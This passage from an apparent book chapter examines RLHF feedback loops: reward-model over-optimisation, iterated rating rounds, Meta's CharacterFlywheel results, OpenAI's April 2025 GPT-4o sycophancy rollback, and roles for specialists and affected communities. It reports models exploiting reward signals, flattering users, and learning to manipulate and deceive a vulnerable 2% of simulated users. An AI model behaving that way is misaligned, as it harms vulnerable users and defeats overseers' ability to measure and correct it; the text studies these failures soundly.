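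One remedy reuses the old comparisons with new weights. It weights each comparison by how much more likely the current model is than the starting model to write both answers. If each answer has become ten times as likely, the comparison counts a hundred times as much. This method beat standard RLHF and DPO on summaries and chatbot prompts without any new labels. But its guarantee weakens as the largest weight grows, because a few old comparisons then determine the result. Reweighting also can't supply judgements that raters never made, such as those about a style of answer that appeared only after training.

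### What repetition should gain

Gao and colleagues used their law to estimate the benefit of new judgements. Suppose the developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and fits a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the true reward becomes

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The table uses the same constants as before, α = 1 and β = 0.5.

| Distance d | KL divergence | True reward, one round | True reward, four rounds |
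|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.69 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 3.24 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 | 4.44 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 | 5.12 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 | 5.42 |

A distance that wiped out the whole gain in one round produces a large gain when split across four rounds. Repetition helps because it reduces the effect of β, which reflects errors on unfamiliar answers. It does not reduce the noise that lowers α.

These figures are too optimistic. The formula implies that the best achievable reward grows in proportion to the number of rounds, without limit. Gao and colleagues say that it must fail beyond some number of rounds, and that the basic law is probably wrong at very short distances. They had not run any repeated rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated them, again treating a reward model's scores as the true reward. Over-optimisation shrank from one round to the next,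 but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and over-optimisation never disappeared.

Results from real raters give one reason to expect improvement to level off. When Bai and colleagues tested their final reward model, it correctly predicted raters' choices 74% of the time for answers from their first model, 70% for answers picked as the best of several, and 67% for answers from models trained in repeated rounds. As the answers improve, the differences between them get harder to judge, and the reward model learns less from each round of comparisons.

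### Repeated rounds in practice

Anthropic updated its models roughly once a week for about five weeks, each time adding the new comparisons to the old ones and training new models on all of them. Training reduces the variety of a model's answers, so it often showed raters several versions at once.

"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" reports a controlled test of this benefit on two models trained with identical settings. One learned from about 44,000 comparisons of the initial model's answers. The other learned from the same number, split evenly between answers from the initial model, answers picked as the best of several, and answers from the repeated rounds. Raters clearly preferred the second model, so the gain did not come simply from having more data. The test covered only helpfulness, because the repeated rounds collected 22,000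 comparisons about helpfulness and none from red teaming.

Meta worked on a larger scale, collecting more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, according to *Llama 2* (2023). The later batches were generally larger, because Meta added raters and the existing ones got faster with practice. Over time, raters marked a sharply rising share of pairs as nearly equal or said they were unsure. The paper attributes this to improvements in the models that wrote the answers.

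*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent account, describes 15 versions of a Meta model for chatting with invented characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta began testing versions internally in January 2024 and launched publicly that July. It tested each of the eight later versions on randomly chosen users for a week, and seven of the versions increased use of the product. Version 14 raised the measure of how regularly people used it by 8.8% and the measure of how much active users used it by 11.2%. These figures don't measure whether people were better off for chatting more.

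Nie and colleagues also measured how quickly a reward model becomes outdated. They trained four reward models, each on all the data collected up to a different date in 2024, and tested each model on every batch. The table shows how often each model predicted the raters' choices in live conversations, where guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model trained on data up to | Batch of 23 September | 18 October | 18 November | 29 December |
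|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| 18 October | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| 18 November | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| 29 December | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

The September model did no better than chance on conversations from less than a month later. It did somewhat better on the other kind of data, in which raters judged the last reply of a finished conversation. There its accuracy was 56–58% on later batches, compared with 72.5% on its own. Each update restored accuracy on new conversations with almost no loss on old ones.

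The drop can't be attributed to the model's new answers alone, because Meta added image generation during these months and the questions put to raters changed with the product. New questions, like new answers, could make an old reward model less accurate. In a separate test that isolates the effect of the prompts, Nie and colleagues trained two copies of one model, one on recent conversations and the other on conversations with older versions. The copy trained on recent prompts raised use by 10.6% compared with the other.

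Version 12 shows over-optimisation in a finished product. The reward model fitted to users' conversations scored version 12's answers above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, when successful versions usually won 50–65% of these comparisons. Another reward model, fitted to conversations with testers inside the company, did so only 43.7% of the time. In a live test with real users, regular use barely changed and the amount of use fell by 2.9%. The reward model used in training had predicted success, so the failure became clear only in the live test. The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two reward models, as a warning.

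### What a new round can make worse

Each round's answers become the next round's data, so a feature that raters slightly overrate can spread. In *CharacterFlywheel*, the share of replies containing emojis more than tripled between the first version and the last, with a spike around versions 11 and 12 that the team brought down by changing the guidelines and the data. To find the cause, the researchers removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 in 120 training steps. The conversations used as prompts already contained emojis from earlier versions, and the model copied that style, so emoji use could grow even when it wasn't rewarded.

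Repeated rounds can also make alternatives disappear. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the weight on the KL penalty is 1. If the model starts out giving both answers equally often, one round of training reproduces the raters' 60–40 split. Every further round that starts from the previous round's model multiplies the odds of A over B by another 1.5.

| Round | Model gives A | Random pairs that contain both A and B |
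|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 48% |
| 2 | 69% | 43% |
| 3 | 77% | 35% |
| 4 | 84% | 28% |
| 5 | 88% | 21% |

After five rounds, raters can choose B in only a fifth of pairs, even though their preferences haven't changed. With a weight of 0.1, the share drops to about 3% after one round. Anthropic avoided this compounding by training a new model each time instead of continuing with the last one, and kept the old comparisons. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* also found that restarting from the original model was the most robust choice, though this limits how far training can go.

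Restarting does not help with answers that were rare to begin with. Li, Oh and Li (2025) point out in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that standard repeated training relies on the model's own randomness to find new answers, so it may never try a good answer that the model almost never gives. Other researchers had added a reward bonus for unexplored answers, but Li and colleagues proved that under the usual KL penalty, a common form of this bonus has no effect on the trained model. Their corrected bonus offsets the penalty's pull toward the starting model. It made the models sample more of the rare answers and generally improved the results.

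Raters change too. Bai and colleagues saw smaller gaps between their models in a later comparison than in an earlier one. They attributed this mainly to a change in how the models picked words, but suspected that raters might have come to expect more after weeks with better models. They also thought that the raters' work had probably improved, and that experienced raters might have moved on to more esoteric conversations. A higher standard does no harm if it applies equally to both answers in a pair, but a change in taste does, because the old comparisons that preserve alternatives also preserve outdated tastes. Suppose 70% of raters liked emojis in 40,000 early comparisons, and 40% like them in 20,000 recent ones. A reward model fitted to all 60,000 would learn from an average preference of 60% and go on rewarding emojis.

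A developer can detect such a change by asking raters to compare the same set of pairs in every round. A single rater's judgement of each pair is a poor basis for this check. In *CharacterFlywheel*, training a reward model on new comparisons raised its accuracy at predicting one randomly chosen rater's verdict only from 59.0% to 60.2%. On pairs where three raters agreed, its accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.0%.

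### When the raters are the users

Companies can run rounds faster if they use feedback from users, but Nie and colleagues found that models predicting users' reactions were unsuitable for training a chatbot directly. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the clarifying question before it, so a model trained on thumbs-ups would learn to answer at length instead of asking. People also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot thanked them or wished them good night, so the reward model gave flattery high scores. The team used these signals only to help choose which sample answers to imitate.

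Feedback from most users can also hide harm to a few. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users, some of whom responded well to manipulation. The models learned to manipulate and deceive those users, even when they made up only 2% of the total, while behaving properly with everyone else. Further safety training and using a model grader to filter out bad answers helped in some settings but backfired in others, producing subtler manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the study shows that training on user approval can produce manipulation, but not how often it does so in real products.

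The problem would hardly show in an average. Suppose 80% of ordinary users approve of an answer, and approval among the vulnerable 2% rises from 50% to 100% because the model has begun telling them what they want to hear. Overall approval rises from 79.4% to 80.4%, which looks like a small improvement in a live test.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of an update that went wrong in this way, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (April 2025) and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in less than a year. The 25 April update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI, it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

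The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembered about a user, and a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

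OpenAI has not published the weight it gave each signal, but an invented example shows how easily a change in weight can reverse which answer the model usually gives. Suppose the main signal favours a candid answer by 1 point and users' clicks favour a flattering one by 2. If the clicks have a weight of 0.4, the candid answer leads by 0.2 points, and if they have a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer leads by the same amount. If the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1 and the model was equally likely to give either answer before this training, raising the clicks' weight from 0.4 to 0.6 cuts the candid answer's share from 88% to 12%.

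OpenAI's automated tests looked good before the release, and the small group of users in a live trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy among those it used to decide whether to release a model. It released the model because of the favourable results, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

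OpenAI finished the release on a Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first account, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

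OpenAI then promised to let behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, block a release even when the measurements looked good. It would also add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and invite some users to try updates before general release. These promises address the decision to release more than the source of the feedback. The people who had doubts were already taking part in the process, but their doubts had no formal weight.

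### Asking the same people again

Another round of feedback corrects a reward model's errors about unfamiliar answers because raters get to see those answers, but it can't correct errors the raters miss. In the simulations by Gao and colleagues and in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, the judge is always right, so each new round moves the reward model closer to the truth. Real raters make mistakes, and each round moves the reward model closer to the judgements of whoever is in the pool, including the mistaken ones. If they prefer persuasive wrong answers, a second round trains the reward model to give high scores to better-written wrong answers.

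Suppose 2% of the population would recognise a particular harm, perhaps from experience. A random pool of 40 raters has a 45% chance of including none of them. If the developer questions the same 40 people in five rounds, the chance of missing the harm stays at 45%. With 40 new people in each round, it falls to about 2%. A lone rater who recognised the harm would still lose every majority vote, so the developer would also have to read the reasons raters give.

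Replacing raters also has drawbacks. New raters need training, and if both the pool and the model change between rounds, a higher score may reflect either change. Nie and colleagues credit their consistent guidelines for how smoothly new data fitted with old. That consistency makes progress easier to measure, but it also carries any omission in the guidelines into each new round. A developer could keep some of the raters each time, replace the rest, and use those who stay to measure how the model has changed.

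None of these teams reports an experiment that varied only the rater pool from round to round. Anthropic's pool changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues say this complicates interpreting their gains from repeated rounds. Meta added raters over the course of the Llama 2 batches. The models improved in both projects, but the published results don't show how much of the improvement came from the change in raters.

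## Ethicists, sociologists and other specialists in the feedback cycle

A developer who replaces some of the raters each round can recruit specialists. An ethicist, a sociologist or a clinician might notice harms that most raters miss, but a specialist who only adds votes changes little. If 27 of 39 raters prefer answer A and the developer adds an ethicist who prefers B, support for A falls only from 69.2% to 67.5%, and a model trained with a weak KL penalty could still choose A almost every time. Specialists can have far more influence by writing the criteria that every rater applies, or by helping decide what happens when raters disagree.

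### Following one prompt through a round

In an invented example, a woman writes that her 84-year-old mother keeps falling but refuses to move into a care home. Her brother wants to tell their mother that she is only going for a two-week stay, and the woman asks for help with the wording. Answer A is a kind, convincing message about a short visit. Answer B declines to write something untrue and offers to help plan an honest conversation. If 24 of 40 raters choose A, standard RLHF trains the reward model to score A somewhat higher, and nobody asks the other 16 why they chose B.

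Specialists could start by finding prompts like this one before anyone rates anything, because random sampling rarely turns up the most sensitive cases. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 33,000 prompts, the number used to train InstructGPT's reward model, would contain about three. A clinician who treats dementia, or a sociologist who studies care of the elderly, would know which facts matter in the care-home case and could write versions that change one fact at a time, such as whether the mother has advanced dementia or is lucid, or whether the brother stands to inherit her house.

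The rating criteria also need work. When raters are asked "Is the answer harmful?", each must decide whether harm to the mother counts. An ethicist might instead ask them whether the answer helps the user deceive someone outside the conversation, and whether it checks that this person can still make the decision herself. The ethicist would then have to test these questions on raters, who may not understand them as intended.

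*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) describes a project in which clinicians wrote rules for mental-health chatbots, and shows how much detail this takes. Two raters sorted users' messages into seven categories, from suicidal ideation to no crisis, and rated severity on five levels. They also explained how they had decided and which edge cases they saw. They had to settle some very specific questions, such as whether a number still counts when someone quotes it only to argue against a target. They decided that it does, but noted that they might revise the decision.

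Next, a sociologist could interview raters on both sides. Some of the 24 may have assumed that the mother has dementia. Others may have liked A's warmer tone, or may come from families in which adult children normally make such decisions. The developer can address the assumption by stating in the prompt whether she has dementia, and the tone by writing a warmer version of B. Only the disagreement over who decides in a family is a conflict of values.

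Someone still has to resolve that conflict. The two raters in the mental-health project agreed beforehand to use the more experienced rater's label wherever they differed. The researchers also kept the other label and recalculated their results with it. A developer could do the same to find out whether a dispute affects the outcome before spending more time on it.

After training, specialists can look for side effects. A model that has learned not to help deceive the mother may also refuse to help plan a surprise party. The person who wrote the criterion is well placed to predict that mistake and test for it.

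### The argument for pluralism in feedback

González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) explain why judgements from varied people might be better, as well as fairer. They draw on social epistemology, the study of how groups come to know things, for three claims:

- Knowledge is spread across people, so the way a group organises its work affects what it finds out. An organisation assessing its own weaknesses learns more by asking staff at every level than by asking only its top managers.
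- Blind spots become visible when people compare points of view. During the Covid-19 pandemic, social scientists and managers of retirement homes helped to expose problematic assumptions in the models that guided policy.
- Social position affects what people notice. Primatologists credited male animals with shaping social hierarchies and overlooked the part females played until more women entered the field.

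González Barman and colleagues use an argument from the philosopher Heather Douglas to answer the objection that letting moral values into the process makes its results less objective. Deciding whether to accept a claim means deciding how much evidence is enough, and that depends partly on how bad a mistake would be, so values can't be kept out. People can still be objective in other ways, for instance by taking a balanced position across a range of values or by reaching conclusions through open discussion with people unlike themselves.

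They propose that a panel with varied backgrounds and values should decide the principles behind the raters' instructions. The panel would also monitor the rating and, when a rater departs from the instructions, ask whether the rater has made a mistake or holds a value nobody had considered. It would not accept every value, and they suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a possible limit, since many countries already accept it, at least on paper. That limit would exclude openly racist views but wouldn't settle the care-home case, because the Declaration protects both liberty and security in old age, and a supporter of either answer could cite it.

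Some of these premises are empirical, and the evidence for them is mixed. People in different social positions judge some answers differently, as the DICES raters did over the lynching tree, but on most conversations their backgrounds explained little. The claim that varied feedback makes a model more accurate has less support. When Ali and colleagues changed whose ratings they trained on, scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. Other premises are about what developers ought to do, such as which values a panel may exclude and whether marginalised groups should get extra weight. Experiments can't settle these.

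González Barman and colleagues also see a conflict between variety and expertise, because raters chosen for their different outlooks may not know enough to judge a technical answer. They suggest, among other things, giving more weight to raters with expertise in the subject. A clinician's ratings would then count for more on whether the mother can make her own decision, but not on whether her children may lie to her.

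### "Helpful, harmless, honest" as unsettled goals

Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, doubt that better feedback would be enough. They trace the goals of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues, who chose them partly because they were "simple and memorable". Askell and colleagues admitted that the goals were somewhat subjective and said that whoever deploys a model must take responsibility for how alignment is defined. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argue that later work, including that of Bai and colleagues, adopted the goals but neglected this warning.

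They find a problem with each goal:

- Harmlessness becomes a choice of the less harmful answer, so a rater may have to approve a harmful one. Raters also judge answers in isolation, while many harms depend on how people use a system.
- Helpfulness tends to mean doing what the user asked, although a helpful person sometimes questions the request.
- Honesty is hard to train because, they argue, language models have no access to their own workings. A model's statement that it is unsure, or its explanation for refusing, is then just more predicted text.

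In the care-home prompt, Answer A helps the daughter but may harm the mother. It is honest with the daughter while helping her deceive someone else. Raters who all accept the three goals could therefore still split 24 to 16.

Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues look for the remedy mostly outside RLHF. They want democratic institutions, law and policy to help decide which values count, and they want developers to build smaller models for limited purposes, whose requirements people can state and check. They also see some use for better feedback, such as showing evaluators the later consequences of a conversation before asking for their judgement. Some of the 24 might change their minds after reading that the mother discovered the lie in the third week.

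Their case also rests partly on testable claims, for example that vague goals make ratings inconsistent and that data workers give the ratings they think Western employers want. They offer only indirect evidence for another empirical claim, that models can't examine their own workings. Their argument that companies shouldn't settle contested values alone doesn't depend on any of these claims.

### OpenAI's work with clinicians

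OpenAI has published figures on its use of mental health specialists. In early September 2025, Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that the company's network had over 90 physicians in 30 countries. By late October, OpenAI described a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them had helped with research on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. They wrote ideal answers, analysed and rated different models' answers, and advised on the overall approach. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) dates the resulting update to 3 October.

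OpenAI also revised the Model Spec, its published principles for how its models should behave. The revision makes it more explicit that a model should respect users' relationships with other people, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress, and pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the new wording came from clinicians.

Psychiatrists and psychologists then rated more than 1,800 answers from the new GPT-5 and earlier models. OpenAI also ran automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area.

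| Area | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | Answers rated | Answers that passed the automated test, previous GPT-5 → new GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 39% | 677 | 27% → 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 630 | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 42% | 507 | 50% → 97% |

The automated tests showed larger improvements. For psychosis and mania, the share of failing answers fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, while clinicians found only 39% fewer undesired answers. The two comparisons used different earlier models and possibly different conversations, so they needn't match. But OpenAI used the same kind of written guide to train the model and to score it. If a guide omits something, the automated test omits it too, whereas a clinician may notice. OpenAI's headline claim, that unsatisfactory answers fell by 65–80%,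 is also an estimate based on its own guides. None of these figures shows how much of the improvement came from the clinicians' work rather than from the other changes OpenAI made.

The clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable, about as often as InstructGPT's contractors did on a different task.

Rating one answer at a time can miss danger that builds up over a long conversation in which no single reply looks wrong. In later updates, OpenAI described training ChatGPT to notice risk that emerges over time and announced tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

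### How often specialists agree

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, provides a much larger sample. Its creators worked with 262 physicians, 186 of whom judged whether answers met particular criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements on 29,511 cases, nearly all judged by two physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They said "met" 77% of the time, so two people answering at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. The physicians' agreement was only a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect.

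Agreement rates of around 75% are found elsewhere in medicine. Two physicians who judged the same 911 items for *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, agreed on 75.6%. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists' readings of breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time, but only 48% for borderline cases. In another study, pathologists who looked at the same borderline biopsy twice repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time.

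Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the sources of the physicians' disagreement. Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case or random. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't separate the two. Physicians disagreed slightly more on value-laden criteria than on factual ones, but this explained only about 1% of the disagreement. That gives limited support to Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues' worry about vague goals, though HealthBench's criteria are already far narrower than "harmless".

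Missing information mattered more. A separate group decision by physicians had labelled each prompt by the kind of uncertainty it contained.

| Kind of uncertainty in the prompt | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Even this explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Still, it suggests that for the care-home prompt, the developer should first find out whether raters are imagining the same mother, because differences in what they imagine may explain more of their disagreement than different views on lying.

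Disagreement can be greater in mental health. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used shared instructions to rate 360 model answers on eight qualities. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores and near 0 when scores barely depend on the answer being rated. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the minimum of 0.40 that researchers usually want. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each described a coherent clinical philosophy, and they differed over how much risk to tolerate and how directive a model should be. Without the interviews, the low agreement would have looked like carelessness. Three people can't show how widespread such differences are, and graded scales leave more room to differ than HealthBench's yes-or-no questions.

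Clinicians who rated chatbots' conversations with teenagers for *SAFE-Teen* (2026) reached a similar conclusion, that the "ground truth of clinical safety" can be quite subjective. Comparing their ratings in two sessions helped them apply the criteria, but they still struggled to agree on how to balance different approaches to safety.

### Specialists compared with lay raters

Specialists don't always agree more than other people, but they may notice different things. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares specialists in communication with crowdworkers. In 48% of the replies that the specialists considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. No two specialists disagreed in that way. The more crowdworkers judge each reply, the more likely one of them is to differ, so the 48% overstates how often a typical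 crowdworker is wrong. Still, a reward model trained on ratings from people who mistake a brush-off for sympathy would give brush-offs a higher score.

Specialists' advantage over other raters may shrink on hard cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers labelling texts, not judging chatbot answers. Agreement between subject specialists fell from 93% to 60% on texts that language models labelled inconsistently, much as it did among careful non-specialists. A developer who sends specialists only the disputed items is therefore choosing the items they are least likely to agree on.

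### Written principles and model graders

Specialists are expensive, and a round of RLHF needs tens of thousands of judgements. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, moves most of the human judgement about harm into a list of written principles and has a model apply them:

1. The model criticises its own answers by the principles and rewrites them, and the developers fine-tune it on the rewritten answers.
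2. A model grader reads pairs of new answers and picks the one that fits a principle better.
3. The developers fit the reward model to the grader's choices and train against it as in ordinary RLHF.

Anthropic still used people's comparisons to train for helpfulness. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite an estimate that ranking answers with a model costs about a tenth as much as using human raters.

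They also quote one of the instructions, which asks for the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would more likely give, and object that these virtues can conflict. In the care-home case, a polite and friendly person might well write the comforting message, while an ethical one might refuse. The grader would have clearer guidance if the principle mentioned deceiving people outside the conversation, but somebody has to notice the gap first. An ethicist has the most influence here, since one added sentence, well or badly worded, can affect every comparison on the subject. The grader's errors also tend to lean the same way, as raters' errors do when many of them consult one chatbot.

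Several studies have checked how closely model graders agree with specialists applying the same criteria. They report macro-F1, a score of up to 1 that weights "met" and "not met" equally however often each occurs. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated HealthBench's check on a sample of 3,000 graded answers and got almost the same result. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested a grader on 1,296 judgements of one model's answers.

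| Test | Model grader's match with physicians | Physicians' match with each other |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, original check | 0.709 | 0.57–0.73, depending on the theme |
| HealthBench, repeated in *Does the Citation Matter?* | 0.707 | Not measured |
| English-language cases in *JHealthBench-L* | 0.667–0.674 | 0.728 |
| *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* | 0.930 | 0.904 |

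A model grader applies criteria written by physicians about as well as another physician would, sometimes slightly worse and sometimes slightly better. On conversations about suicide risk, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports that the grader broadly agreed with experienced clinicians and was usually more cautious than they were when they disagreed. The grader also gave very consistent ratings when it judged the same conversation again, which people often fail to do.

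These checks measure whether the grader applies the criteria as specialists do, but not whether the criteria are right, so a grader that applied a bad rule perfectly would get a perfect score. If graders take over the routine comparisons, specialists are most useful for writing the criteria and for reading samples of the results without referring to the criteria.

### Objections to relying on specialists

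Philosophers dispute whether anyone can be an expert on moral questions. We can often recognise other experts by their results, such as whether a doctor's prognosis was accurate or an engineer's bridge stayed up. But later events can't prove that an ethicist was right to say a daughter should tell her mother the truth. A layperson therefore has no independent way to tell a good moral adviser from a confident one, and ethicists disagree about basic principles. Defenders of moral expertise reply that ethics involves skills others can recognise, such as drawing a useful distinction or showing that a view has consequences its holder would reject.

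Most of the work in a round needs only those skills. An ethicist might suggest separating mothers who can decide for themselves from those who can't. The developer can show raters this distinction and check whether they accept it and whether they disagree less, so nobody has to defer to the ethicist. The objection applies less to sociologists, because how families make such decisions is a factual question. The objection is serious when an ethicist rules on the remaining conflict of values, since the developer would then be relying on the ethicist's verdict. Recording that ruling as a policy choice, with the name of whoever made it, would be more accurate than recording it as the correct answer.

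Specialists may also share an outlook. They have had similar training, nearly all have degrees, and the developer picks them. The communication specialists who never contradicted each other about dismissive replies may have been more perceptive than the crowdworkers, or may have learned the same definitions. The psychiatrists' disagreements show that a shared profession doesn't guarantee a shared view. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compares 90 physicians, mostly residents, with a more senior group of 45, and reports substantial but uneven agreement. Both studies concern differences within a profession, but a whole profession can also differ from the public. In the DICES data, the company's safety expert was far stricter than most lay raters. A developer can reduce the risk of a shared outlook by recruiting specialists who are known to disagree, replacing some of them each round and letting lay raters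 challenge the criteria.

Finally, a developer can ignore the advice. Like the data workers whom Ziems and colleagues describe, a specialist on a short contract may have no say in which values come first. Some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update, but the company released it anyway. A specialist's involvement can also make a bad decision look better. Advice carries weight if the developer commits to a procedure in advance, such as holding a release until a named manager gives a written answer to a specialist's written objection. Publishing the number of objections and their outcomes would let outsiders see whether the procedure works, but the developer could still abandon it. González Barman and colleagues leave it to developers to set up their panel, and a company can dissolve a panel it created. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues' call for law and public institutions is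 strongest on this point, because a company can't dissolve those.

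## Affected communities in the feedback cycle

In the care-home example, the mother has the most at stake but never uses the chatbot. Her daughter writes the prompt, and raters choose between two answers. An ethicist or a sociologist can draw attention to the mother's interests, but neither faces having to leave home. A developer who wants judgements from people in the mother's position has to recruit them and then decide how much weight to give their judgements relative to everyone else's.

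### Users, the public and the people affected

Users have the most direct claim to judge answers, because they know what they were asking for and are the first to notice when an answer fails them. But they judge an answer by what it does for them. A daughter who asks for help writing to her mother could be entirely satisfied with a message that deceives her mother.

The case for consulting a representative sample of the public rests on fairness. A widely used model affects many people who never use it, and random sampling gives each of them an equal chance of a say. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) draws on the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that people who disagree about principles may still accept the outcome of a fair procedure. The drawback is that someone who has never thought about care homes gets as much influence as a woman about to be sent to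 one.

Two separate arguments support involving affected communities in feedback. The first is that people harmed by a decision should have more influence over it than people who aren't, even if outsiders understand the harm perfectly. The second is that affected people understand the harm better. Huang and colleagues note that people who suffer disproportionately from a harm are well placed to recognise it. A developer can test the second argument by comparing what community members and outsiders notice, as the DICES researchers could with the lynching tree conversation.

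A model can affect so many people that the category needs a boundary. Ziems and colleagues give the example of a model that helps physicians write clinical notes. Patients never use it, but its mistakes can harm them, and it also affects their families, insurers and hospital administrators. There is no formula for choosing among these people, but Ziems and colleagues suggest asking who has had little say in the design, who is most likely to suffer harm now or later, and who might benefit in unintended ways. For the care-home prompt, this would mean starting with older people who depend on relatives, then the relatives themselves. Care-home owners also have an interest, but they face less risk and have other ways to make themselves heard.

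### Why a random sample is not enough

If 2% of adults are older people who rely on relatives for daily help, the chance that a random panel of n raters includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is 9.6% for five raters, 33% for 20 and 87% for 100.

One rater gives little representation to this group, which makes up about 2% of the population. A hundred random raters have only a 5% chance of including at least five of its members, and a developer would need about 460 to be 95% sure of including five. Quotas that match the population, like those in the sortition experiment, would reserve only two places in a hundred. The inexpensive solution is to recruit members of the group directly and give them more places than their share of the population.

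Reserving places for a group doesn't guarantee it influence. Suppose 80% of the older people prefer the answer that refuses to deceive the mother, while only 30% of everyone else do. In a random pool, that answer wins 31% of the votes. If older people hold a third of the places, it wins 47% and still loses. They would need 40% of the places to tie. The developer might also weight the results back to population shares, which is correct for estimating public opinion but cancels the effect of the extra places. Reserved places therefore mainly show what a group thinks. To act on the finding, a developer has to report the group's verdict separately or let the group write some of the criteria.

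Statistical prediction can't make up for having too few raters from a group either. In *Chain of Alignment* (2024), researchers asked a representative US sample how chatbots should behave in conversations about mental health. Participants wrote more than 1,000 statements, too many for everyone to vote on, so the researchers predicted the missing votes and combined them with the real ones for each demographic group. Prediction saves time for a large group, but a group with two or three members is represented mostly by predictions, as in jury learning.

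### Four attempts to ask people directly

In four recent projects, researchers asked people outside the company or laboratory what a model should do. These were STELA (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), the work by Huang and colleagues, the survey in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), and the method that Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell tried with two groups in *CALMA* (2025).

| Project | Participants | Procedure | Product | Model trained on it? |
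|---|---|---|---|---|
| STELA | 44 people from under-represented US communities | Focus groups discussed sample dialogues | One set of rules | No |
| Huang and colleagues | 1,002 US adults | Proposed principles and voted on them online | A list of principles containing 95 ideas | Yes, a research model |
| OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked four answers per prompt and gave reasons | Changes to the Model Spec | None reported |
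| Soni and colleagues | MIT students and professionals from India | Chatted with a model, labelled its answers, discussed the labels | Qualities by which to judge a history tutor | No |

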